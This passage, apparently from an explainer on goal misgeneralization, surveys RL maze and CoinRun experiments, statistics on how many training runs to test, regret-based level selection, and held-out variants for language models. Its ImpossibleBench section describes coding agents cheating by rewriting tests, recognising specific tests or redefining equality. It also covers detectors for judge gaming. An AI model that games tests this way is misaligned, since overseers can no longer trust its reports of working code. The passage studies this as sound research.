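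Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test to remove these differences. They drew new lines and gems in pure colours and kept every maze at 5 by 5 cells. They also removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and ended the episode when it touched either. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made hundreds of runs practical.

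Each agent played the same 1,000 unseen levels. The researchers measured skill by the average length of an episode, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They measured preference by the share of levels on which the agent reached a given object first. To calibrate the preference measure, they put an invisible object in the maze beside a yellow line, and agents stepped on it by accident about 20% of the time on the way to the line. A score of 80% for one object therefore already means a full preference for it, and a much higher score suggests that the agent was steering around the other object.

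In the first experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line, differing only in their random initial weights and training levels. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several that moved just as skilfully had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

Their explanation is based on how the network receives colour. It receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. The table shows what appears in each grid on a black background.

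| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (goal in training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

In training, an agent earns the same reward whether it finds the yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees the green line exactly as it saw the yellow one. The first agent seems to follow colour and the second shape, but the difference is which grid each happened to use.

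To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds, since the original wall and floor textures made some colours easier to see than others. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, as it should if the explanation is right. The prediction accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek call less robust than they expected.

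One result contradicts the simple version of the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red input grid contains anything, and expected the agents to agree with each other. When the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they still split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. They suggest that a 5-by-5 maze may be too simple for an agent to learn a meaningful idea of shape, so more complex agents might show a real preference between colour and shape.

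To look for rare behaviour, they then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than a random policy when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and strongly preferred purple lines.

These agents' unusual results are unlikely to be due to chance in the test levels, because 1,000 levels leave an uncertainty of only about three points. How often such agents occur is much less certain. The researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and a search like that will always find some extreme values. One case in 512 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

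### How many training runs

If a behaviour appears in one training run in 512, then the chance that $r$ runs include at least one such agent is

$$1 - \left(\frac{511}{512}\right)^r.$$

Farebrother and colleagues used five runs for each Atari score, and five runs give about 1%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,530 runs. On one graphics processor, those would take about six weeks in the small maze, or about seven years at the original 40 hours per run.

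The rule of three applies here too, with training runs in place of levels. With fewer than about 30 runs, the approximation $3/r$ is too rough, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Training runs, none with the bad behaviour | Highest rate still compatible with this | Chance of having caught a 1-in-512 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 2% |
| 59 | 5% | 11% |
| 100 | 3% | 18% |
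| 512 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1,530 | 0.2% | 95% |

A training method that goes wrong almost half the time could produce five clean runs. Five runs are still worth doing, because they would very probably reveal a method that nearly always goes wrong.

Extra levels cannot make up for missing runs. With $R$ runs and $L$ levels per run, the standard error of the method's average score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{RL}}.$$

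Suppose the agents' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 50%. Five runs with 100 levels each give a standard error of 9.2 points. Using 10,000 levels per run lowers it only to 8.9, whereas 20 runs with 100 levels each lower it to 4.6. It is better to publish the result of every run, not just the average, because four agents that always take the gem and one that never does have the same average as five agents that take it 80% of the time.

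Someone who has trained one agent and wants to know what that agent will do doesn't need more training runs, and should spend the whole testing budget on variants and levels. In the white-line experiment, the other 511 agents would have been a poor guide to the behavior of the one that preferred white gems.

However, the result describes only that particular network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of behaviour may hold for one saved copy of a model and fail after someone retrains it with different randomness. The risk remains even when runs share the same pretrained model and differ only in a short final stage of training, as the 100 copies of BERT show. A developer who retrains an agent, or trains it further, needs to run the variants again.

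## What happens when a failed variant is added to training?

The agent usually stops failing that variant if training includes enough of the changed levels and they differ enough from the old ones. But the variant then no longer shows how the agent behaves in situations that training left out, so a developer who repairs an agent this way needs other variants to check the result.

### How many changed levels it takes

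Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin at a random place. Agents trained with a 2% share ran past relocated coins much less often than agents trained with none, and larger shares helped further. That 2% is about 2,000 levels if these agents trained on the team's usual 100,000. The team tried no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller share could also help in CoinRun.

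In the maze, the team varied how far the cheese moved instead of how often. Every training level placed the cheese within a region at the top right, whose size ranged from 1 to 16 across agents. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the team somewhat, because the corner had become an unreliable guide. For example, the agent that Mini and colleagues studied had trained with cheese all over a 5-by-5 area, and it still missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged.

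Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a smaller change to training was enough. They chose the coin's horizontal position at random, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it, even though they could have earned full reward in training by running to the last fifth and only then looking for the coin. The results average 10 training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each agent.

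It is unclear why a narrow range worked in CoinRun but not in the maze. The DeepMind agents had memory and were trained with a different algorithm. The games also differ in that a character crossing a CoinRun level passes fairly close to most coins, while a mouse on its way to the corner may never come near the cheese.

Sometimes the parameter that needs more variety is episode length rather than a position. Shah and colleagues also built a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but each one destroys a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the monster-free stage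 and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the amount of the failed variant in training most systematically, using the three grid worlds described earlier (cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests). For each world they wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another that produced mostly distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal can lead to worse results. Each training level came from the second generator with probability $\alpha$, which they varied from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then scored every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

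With ordinary training, which draws new levels at random from the mixture, agents failed the test until the added variant made up about 10% of levels in the corner and key worlds and about 1% in the dish world. Below those shares, they kept their skill but pursued the proxy goal.

| Game | Change to the training levels | Result when the goal varies fully |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin anywhere in 2% of levels | Much less goal misgeneralization |
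| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Cheese anywhere in a corner region, all levels | Location remains a proxy until the region is quite large |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin in the rightmost 20%, all levels | Agent collects coins anywhere |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere in a share of levels | Needs a share of about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart in a share of levels | Needs about 1% |
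| Keys and chests | More keys than chests in a share of levels | Needs about 10% |

No single percentage applies to every game, and even within the dish world the percentage depends on the agent's input. The 1% applies when the dish fills six of the agent's input grids and the cheese fills one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave each object one grid, even ordinary training became fairly robust at smaller percentages.

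Training can also include too much of the new variant. Agents that trained only on key-rich levels did poorly on the original levels, where keys were scarce, because they had never trained on them. Training should therefore mix the changed levels with the original ones.

All of these experiments included the changed levels in training from the start, so they show how to prevent a wrong goal, which may be easier than correcting one in an agent that already has it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour in new environments. A developer who wants to rely on the percentages above should therefore retrain the agent from the beginning.

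### Why rare levels may change nothing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about ordinary training, which tries to maximise average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training can end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels $\alpha$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal everywhere.

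The proof is short. On non-distinguishing levels, a proxy-seeker loses nothing. On the rest it loses at most 1 per level, and those levels are only a share $\alpha$ of the total. Its average return in training is therefore

$$V(\text{proxy-seeker}) \ge V(\text{best}) - \alpha \ge V(\text{best}) - \varepsilon,$$

which is close enough to the best for training to stop there. After deployment, a share $\beta$ of levels distinguishes the goals by a margin of $C$, and the same policy falls more than $\beta C$ short. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\varepsilon = 2\%$, $\beta = 100\%$ and $C = 0.5$, a loss of at most 0.01 in training becomes a loss of more than 0.5 in use.

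The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Which policy an agent learns depends on the network and the algorithm, and the theorem leaves both out. The theorem also covers the worst case, whereas the incentive during training is $\alpha$ multiplied by the average amount that the proxy-seeker loses on a changed level. In the illustrative CoinRun figures used earlier, a coin-seeker gets 90% of relocated coins and an agent that runs right gets 55%. With 2% of levels changed, seeking the coin raises the training score by only $0.02 \times 0.35$, or 0.7 percentage points. Langosco's agents nevertheless responded to a reward difference of roughly that size, whereas the mouse in the corner world did not respond when 1% of levels were changed, so the size of the incentive can't be the whole explanation.

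Longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$ and so make a given share of distinguishing levels more effective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish world. With a 0.1% share, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did worse than most of the methods described next did in 200 million.

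### Training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short

Instead of waiting for rare levels to come up, a program can look for levels on which the agent does badly and train on those. It needs a measure of "badly" that takes into account what is possible on each level. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

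The table uses illustrative numbers to show why regret works better than a low score for a mouse that has learned to run to the corner.

| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Walls on every side of the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese away from the route to the corner | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

A program that selects levels for low scores would choose impossible ones, from which no agent can learn anything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested this. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels the program collected were impossible, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels in the corner world. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

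The experiments tested two existing methods that search for levels with high regret. One, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two rounds out of three, it draws new levels from the training mixture, lets the agent play them without learning, estimates the regret, and keeps the levels where it is highest. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store, and the program updates their regret estimates. The other method, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random edits to the levels just used after each round of training, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It keeps the edited levels if their regret is high, so one useful level can lead to many similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

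A second theorem covers the ideal version of this training, in which an adversary always finds the mixture of levels with the highest regret. If the policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest value that any policy can achieve, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every mixture of levels in the space, including the one it encounters after deployment. This holds however rare distinguishing levels were in the training mixture. When the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on all levels at once, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture.

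This guarantee holds only if the levels the agent will meet belong to the space the adversary searches. The reward must also match the intended goal on those levels. Regret-based training would not have helped Osei's cleaning robot, for example, because its sensor also rewarded hidden dirt. Finally, the adversary must find the true maximum; if it falls short by $\delta$, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

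The remaining condition is that the agent sees the whole level, which is not true in CoinRun because the view scrolls. Suppose a mouse must choose between two corridors without seeing which holds the cheese, and a wrong choice ends the episode. It can only guess, so its regret stays at about 0.5. On another level, with the cheese in plain view, the mouse has a regret of 0.4 that training could remove. An adversary that looks only for the highest regret keeps choosing the corridors. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identify this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible bound on its regret, the adversary samples only levels where the agent cannot improve.

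### Results and failures of regret-based training

In the corner world, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret values did well in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, training would have included about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million if each of the 256 parallel copies of the game received one new level per round. But a training run in the corner or dish world took about 80 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40.

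In each of the other combinations, agents still learned the proxy goal when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some very low threshold, because prioritized level replay can only reuse levels that the mixture has already produced, and ACCEL could only copy and modify them. At a share of zero, neither method had any distinguishing levels to find. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed the edits to move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at a share of zero. But someone then has to know that the position of the cheese is worth varying and make it adjustable, and a tester needs the same knowledge to build the variant.

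In the maps of 122 cheese positions described earlier, raising the share of changed levels also shrank the area where agents failed, but they still failed at some positions. A mouse that fails at 6 of the 122 positions and succeeds at the rest still has a 95% success rate. A developer who adds a variant to training should therefore draw such a map before and after, for several wall layouts, to check whether the failures disappeared or only moved.

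Another weakness, exposed by the world with keys and chests, is that the best possible return on a level is generally unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it exactly only because their worlds are small, and even then the world with keys and chests required checking 21,600 possible collection orders for each level. Their practical alternative subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there.

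That estimate is too low when the agent has never done well on a level. Suppose the best possible return on a key-rich level is 2.9, but the agent has never scored more than 1.6 and now averages 1.5. Its true regret is 1.4, but its estimated regret is 0.1. An ordinary level where it once scored 2.9 and now averages 2.5 has an estimated regret of 0.4, so the program prioritizes that level, even though the agent has more to learn from the key-rich one. Chests are rare on key-rich levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in this world, probably because it could edit levels and so followed the wrong estimates further.

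Estimating regret is still a research problem. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. This criterion could overlook a level on which the agent always pursues the proxy and so always fails. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. The estimate they propose did better in their experiments. The key world would be a good test of it, because the difficulty there is finding levels that the agent has never played well.

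### How the repair weakens the test

Before the repair, a good score on relocated coins was strong evidence. In the earlier example, collecting ten coins out of ten made coin-seeking about 138 times as likely, relative to running right, as it had been before the test. That figure depends on the two kinds of agent scoring differently. After training with coins in random places, few agents that just run right will be left, and the tester has to worry about other proxies. An agent might, for instance, head for any small yellow object. On levels where the coin is the only such object, this agent and a true coin-seeker both collect it 90% of the time, and ten successes multiply the odds by

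$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.90}\right)^{10} = 1.$$

Adding the failed variant to training may well make the agent more likely to learn the right goal, because training no longer rewards one of the wrong ones. But passing that variant afterwards gives almost no evidence about which of the remaining goals the agent learned.

In the maze experiments with two objects, the yellow line's random position ruled out location as a proxy, but training runs still differed in whether the agent followed colour or shape. A developer who had fixed a corner-seeking mouse by varying its goal's position in training would face the same problem, and testing more random positions would not reveal which feature the agent had learned to follow.

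A developer can also fit an agent to a variant without training on it, by using scores on the variant to decide which agent to keep. Suppose each training run has a one-in-five chance of producing an agent that passes the variant despite having the wrong goal, and otherwise produces an agent that fails. A developer who retrains up to five times and keeps the first agent to pass has a $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of ending up with an agent that has the wrong goal. Adjusting the network, the reward or the learning rate until the score on the variant improves also fits the agent to the variant.

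Reusing the same levels and reusing the same variant cause different problems. If 20 agents with a true success rate of 80% each play 256 levels, the best of them will score about 85% by luck. The tester can easily correct this by generating 256 fresh levels for the chosen agent. Fresh levels don't solve the second problem, because they change the same parameter as before. Only a different kind of change can show whether the agent has learned a proxy that the old variant doesn't reveal.

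### Keeping variants in reserve

One remedy is to divide the variants into two groups before any repair begins. The developer can use one group freely, for diagnosis and as extra training levels, and sets the other aside until the agent is finished. It is better to divide the variants by parameter than to put half the coin positions in each group, which would leave both groups testing the same thing. If the developer's group moves the coin, for example, the reserved group might add a decoy object of the same colour or change how an episode ends.

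Several of the experiments above do part of this. Shah and colleagues trained with coins in the last fifth of the level and tested with coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese in a corner region and tested with cheese anywhere in the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the changed training levels to a corner region and tested on the whole maze. Ordinary training did badly there for every size of region, while regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. These tests are stricter than the one behind the 2% result in CoinRun, where the changed training levels had coins placed at random, as in the test levels. But each test varied the same parameter as training, only over a wider range.

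The developer has to use reserved variants sparingly. If the agent fails one and the developer uses that failure to guide the next repair, the variant moves into the developer's group and has to be replaced in the reserve. Replacements are limited because a generator has only so many fixed features that can be changed while leaving the right behaviour clear. A record of which variants have influenced training, including those used only to choose between agents, lets an outsider see how much of the reserve is still unused. It also helps if someone other than the developer holds the reserve and reports only whether the agent passed, because a detailed account of each failure makes it easier to repair that failure alone.

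Variants that have gone into training can still show whether the repair worked and whether later training has undone it.

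## How are such variants built for language models?

Language models first learn to continue text, and developers now train many of them further by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and coding exercises. These tasks have features that stay the same throughout training. For example, every number in a collection of school problems may matter to the answer, and the tests in a coding exercise normally agree with the written instructions. Changing such a feature creates a held-out variant, as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

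Testing a language model on new questions from the same source is only equivalent to testing an agent on fresh levels from the same generator. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) compares models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. Both gave nearly the same scores, so the benchmark left little room to show that one training method generalises better than another. Methods with strong scores still struggled when the researchers changed the distribution or difficulty of the problems, or posed counterfactual ones.

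### New names, numbers and clauses

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. It became so popular that its test questions may have ended up in models' training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned 100 of those questions into templates, replacing the names and numbers with variables and adding conditions that keep the answer sensible. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions. Each template works as a small generator, and each filled-in question is a level.

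The proxy goal here is to recall the memorized answer to a familiar question. Recall still works when only the names change, but it fails when the numbers change, because the answer changes too. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and scores fell further with new numbers than with new names. With both changed, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0% on the original 100 questions to 79.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%.

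The team also varied the number of clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which lowers the total to $18. The table gives accuracy in percent for four models from 2024.

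| Model | One clause fewer | Standard template | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Adding useful clauses mostly makes the problem harder. It can reveal a proxy goal only if the tester looks at the wrong answers, because accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong method from a miscalculation. A model that applies the familiar two-price method to the three-price question would answer $31, while a model that chose the right method and miscalculated would probably answer something else.

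Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem tests for a clearer proxy, using every number in the text. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice 44, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were replicating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

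### How much of the drop survived

Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test compared the 50 variant scores with the original score as if that score were exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88% of those right, which is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 94%, and it averaged 82.1% on the variants. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) argues for a test that allows for this uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under that test's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions and think that extensive significance testing would add little to their main point.

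A better comparison uses the fact that each original question has its own 50 variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, then tested whether the variants were harder than the originals after accounting for this. They re-ran 20 of the open models. Eight performed significantly differently on the variants, compared with about one expected by chance, before correcting for having tested 20 models.

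Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers, because Mirzadeh's team had widened the ranges slightly to get enough valid fillings for each template. To measure the effect, Długosz's team added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so a question with a 20 and a 300 scores about 3.8. Once they allowed for this score, four of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop, so the new numbers had tested arithmetic as well as recall. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and the maths model Mathstral, they found no explanation except learned patterns. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and came from the 2024 list.

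*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, retested the effect of irrelevant clauses on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. On the 945 usable questions, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024.

They then had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and it kept only 117. For example, it accepted the detail that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected the detail that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, which a reasonable solver might take into account. On those 117 questions, the drops shrank to between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

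The accuracy drop also vanished for GPT-4o, tested in the same version that was available to Mirzadeh's team in 2024. The questions therefore explain the difference better than progress in the models does. Many of the added clauses had changed what a sensible answer would be, so failing those questions was not a sign of a proxy goal.

One weakness of the retest is that a language model, GPT-5.5, filtered the clauses. Clauses that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant are probably easy for other models to ignore. Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was only 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of several points. Human judges who had not seen the models' answers would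 give a firmer result.

### Edits that break the familiar method

A model can pass every test that changes only the numbers by learning a method for each type of question. Its proxy goal is then to apply the method that usually works for similar-looking questions. To distinguish this from solving the problem, the tester has to change the question so that the usual method is wrong but it still looks almost the same.

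Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, built such variants by hand. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and edited each one twice. The original method still works after the simple edit but not after the hard one. Both edits are small and change the answer, and a second annotator checked each one.

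In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which allows 20 of 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit together and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

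| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. The scores date from 2024 and early 2025 and do not describe current models. The drop also overstates how often models relied on the proxy, because the edited problems need deeper mathematics as well as a different method. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a memorised method or assumption. With only 20 answers, the true rate for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. For most models, less than 10% of the errors repeated the original problem's answer, so the models were rarely reciting a memorised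 result.

A further experiment encouraged the model to reuse the old method by first showing it the original problem and its solution. This helped nearly every model on simple edits. On hard edits, it corrected many wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5% overall.

Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. Like the wall-following mouse, such a program solves the variant even if the model would not have recognised that the old method fails.

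### Tests that contradict the instructions

In coding tasks, the developer wants a program that does what the instructions describe, but the reward usually comes from passing automatic tests, so passing the tests is the proxy goal. The two goals coincide as long as the tests agree with the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes this by using tests that conflict with the instructions.

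ImpossibleBench starts from two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has real faults to repair in large software projects. A language model edited the tests to make two versions of each benchmark. In the one-off version, one expected result is changed to a wrong one, such as 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a contradictory one is added, so no honest program can pass both. For SWE-bench, ImpossibleBench kept only the edits whose tests failed on both the known correct repair and the unrepaired code. Each version has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks.

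The agent could read and change the test files and submit up to ten times. Its instructions gave the written description priority over the tests, forbade changing the tests, and asked it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and an honest agent scores 0%. GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model in the comparison, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

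A high score on this variant is strong evidence that the agent aimed to pass the tests. A low score is weaker evidence that it pursued the intended goal, because an agent too weak to cheat also scores zero. Zhong and colleagues therefore report each model's score on the unaltered benchmark alongside its cheating rate. On SWE-bench, models cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form, which fits the idea that cheating takes some skill.

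The wording of the instructions greatly changed the results. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The loosest prompt told the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so the intended goal was unclear. The second loosest asked the agent only to follow the description and forbade changing the tests, but the agents still cheated. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These models date from 2025, and later models need to be tested separately.

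Passing an ordinary task does not prove cheating, so each solution has to be judged. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of doing this on LiveCodeBench problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra tests hidden from the agent added very little. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, such judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the projects are large.

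A tester can also keep the task the same and change what the model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure whether a model seeks reward, and one of its opening examples is the CoinRun agent.

### Stress tests for the score itself

When the reward comes from a judge's opinion instead of a fixed set of tests, a model may learn to please the judge, for example through layout. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) looks for this by changing features that should not matter, such as format, and checking that the meaning stays the same. If the score depends more on those features than on content, the test flags the output as gaming. In reinforcement learning, the irrelevant feature may be a fault in a simulator's physics.

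| Setting | Labelled cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 15 environments and 5 algorithms | 2,156 episodes | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models, 4 tasks and 2 judges | 1,200 outputs | 74.2% | 78.6% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were gaming, and recall is the share of gaming that the test flagged. People labelled the 1,200 language model outputs. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same team (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), describes how the episodes were labelled. A panel of five researchers and practitioners first agreed on the true objective of each environment. Three reinforcement learning experts then labelled the episodes independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.847.

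The reinforcement learning figures are also in doubt because that earlier paper reports the same 78.4% and 81.7% for a different method, a set of six programs that look for anomalies such as sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions. Two methods are unlikely to agree to a decimal place on both measures, so it is unclear which one the figures describe. The 2025 programs also had their thresholds tuned on the same 2,156 episodes.

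Precision would change in use even if the figures were exact. If a share $\pi$ of cases involves gaming, and the test has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest cases, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If one in five labelled episodes was gaming, a precision of 78.4% implies that $f$ is about 5.6%. If only one episode in 50 is gaming in practice, precision falls to about 23%, so most alarms are false. The test can therefore pick out episodes for a person to read, but an alarm alone is not enough to conclude that an episode is gaming.

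Akter and colleagues found that tracking how closely the score follows the true objective carried over directly from reinforcement learning to language models, but that the perturbations had to be adapted to each domain.

### When "held out" is an assumption

People who test language models rarely know what the training text contained, so they are usually guessing when they call a variant held out. The developer of a CoinRun agent, by contrast, knows that no training level had its coin on the left.

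A tester can sometimes find hints of stored solutions in a model's scores. MATH has a public training part and a test part, and Huang and colleagues edited problems from both. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training part and 5.2% of those from the test part. After simple edits, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively. The advantage on training problems disappeared when details changed, as it would if the model had stored solutions. Without a known training part, the tester has only indirect signs, such as higher scores on the original questions than on their variants, and larger numbers or harder wording in the variants can also cause that gap.

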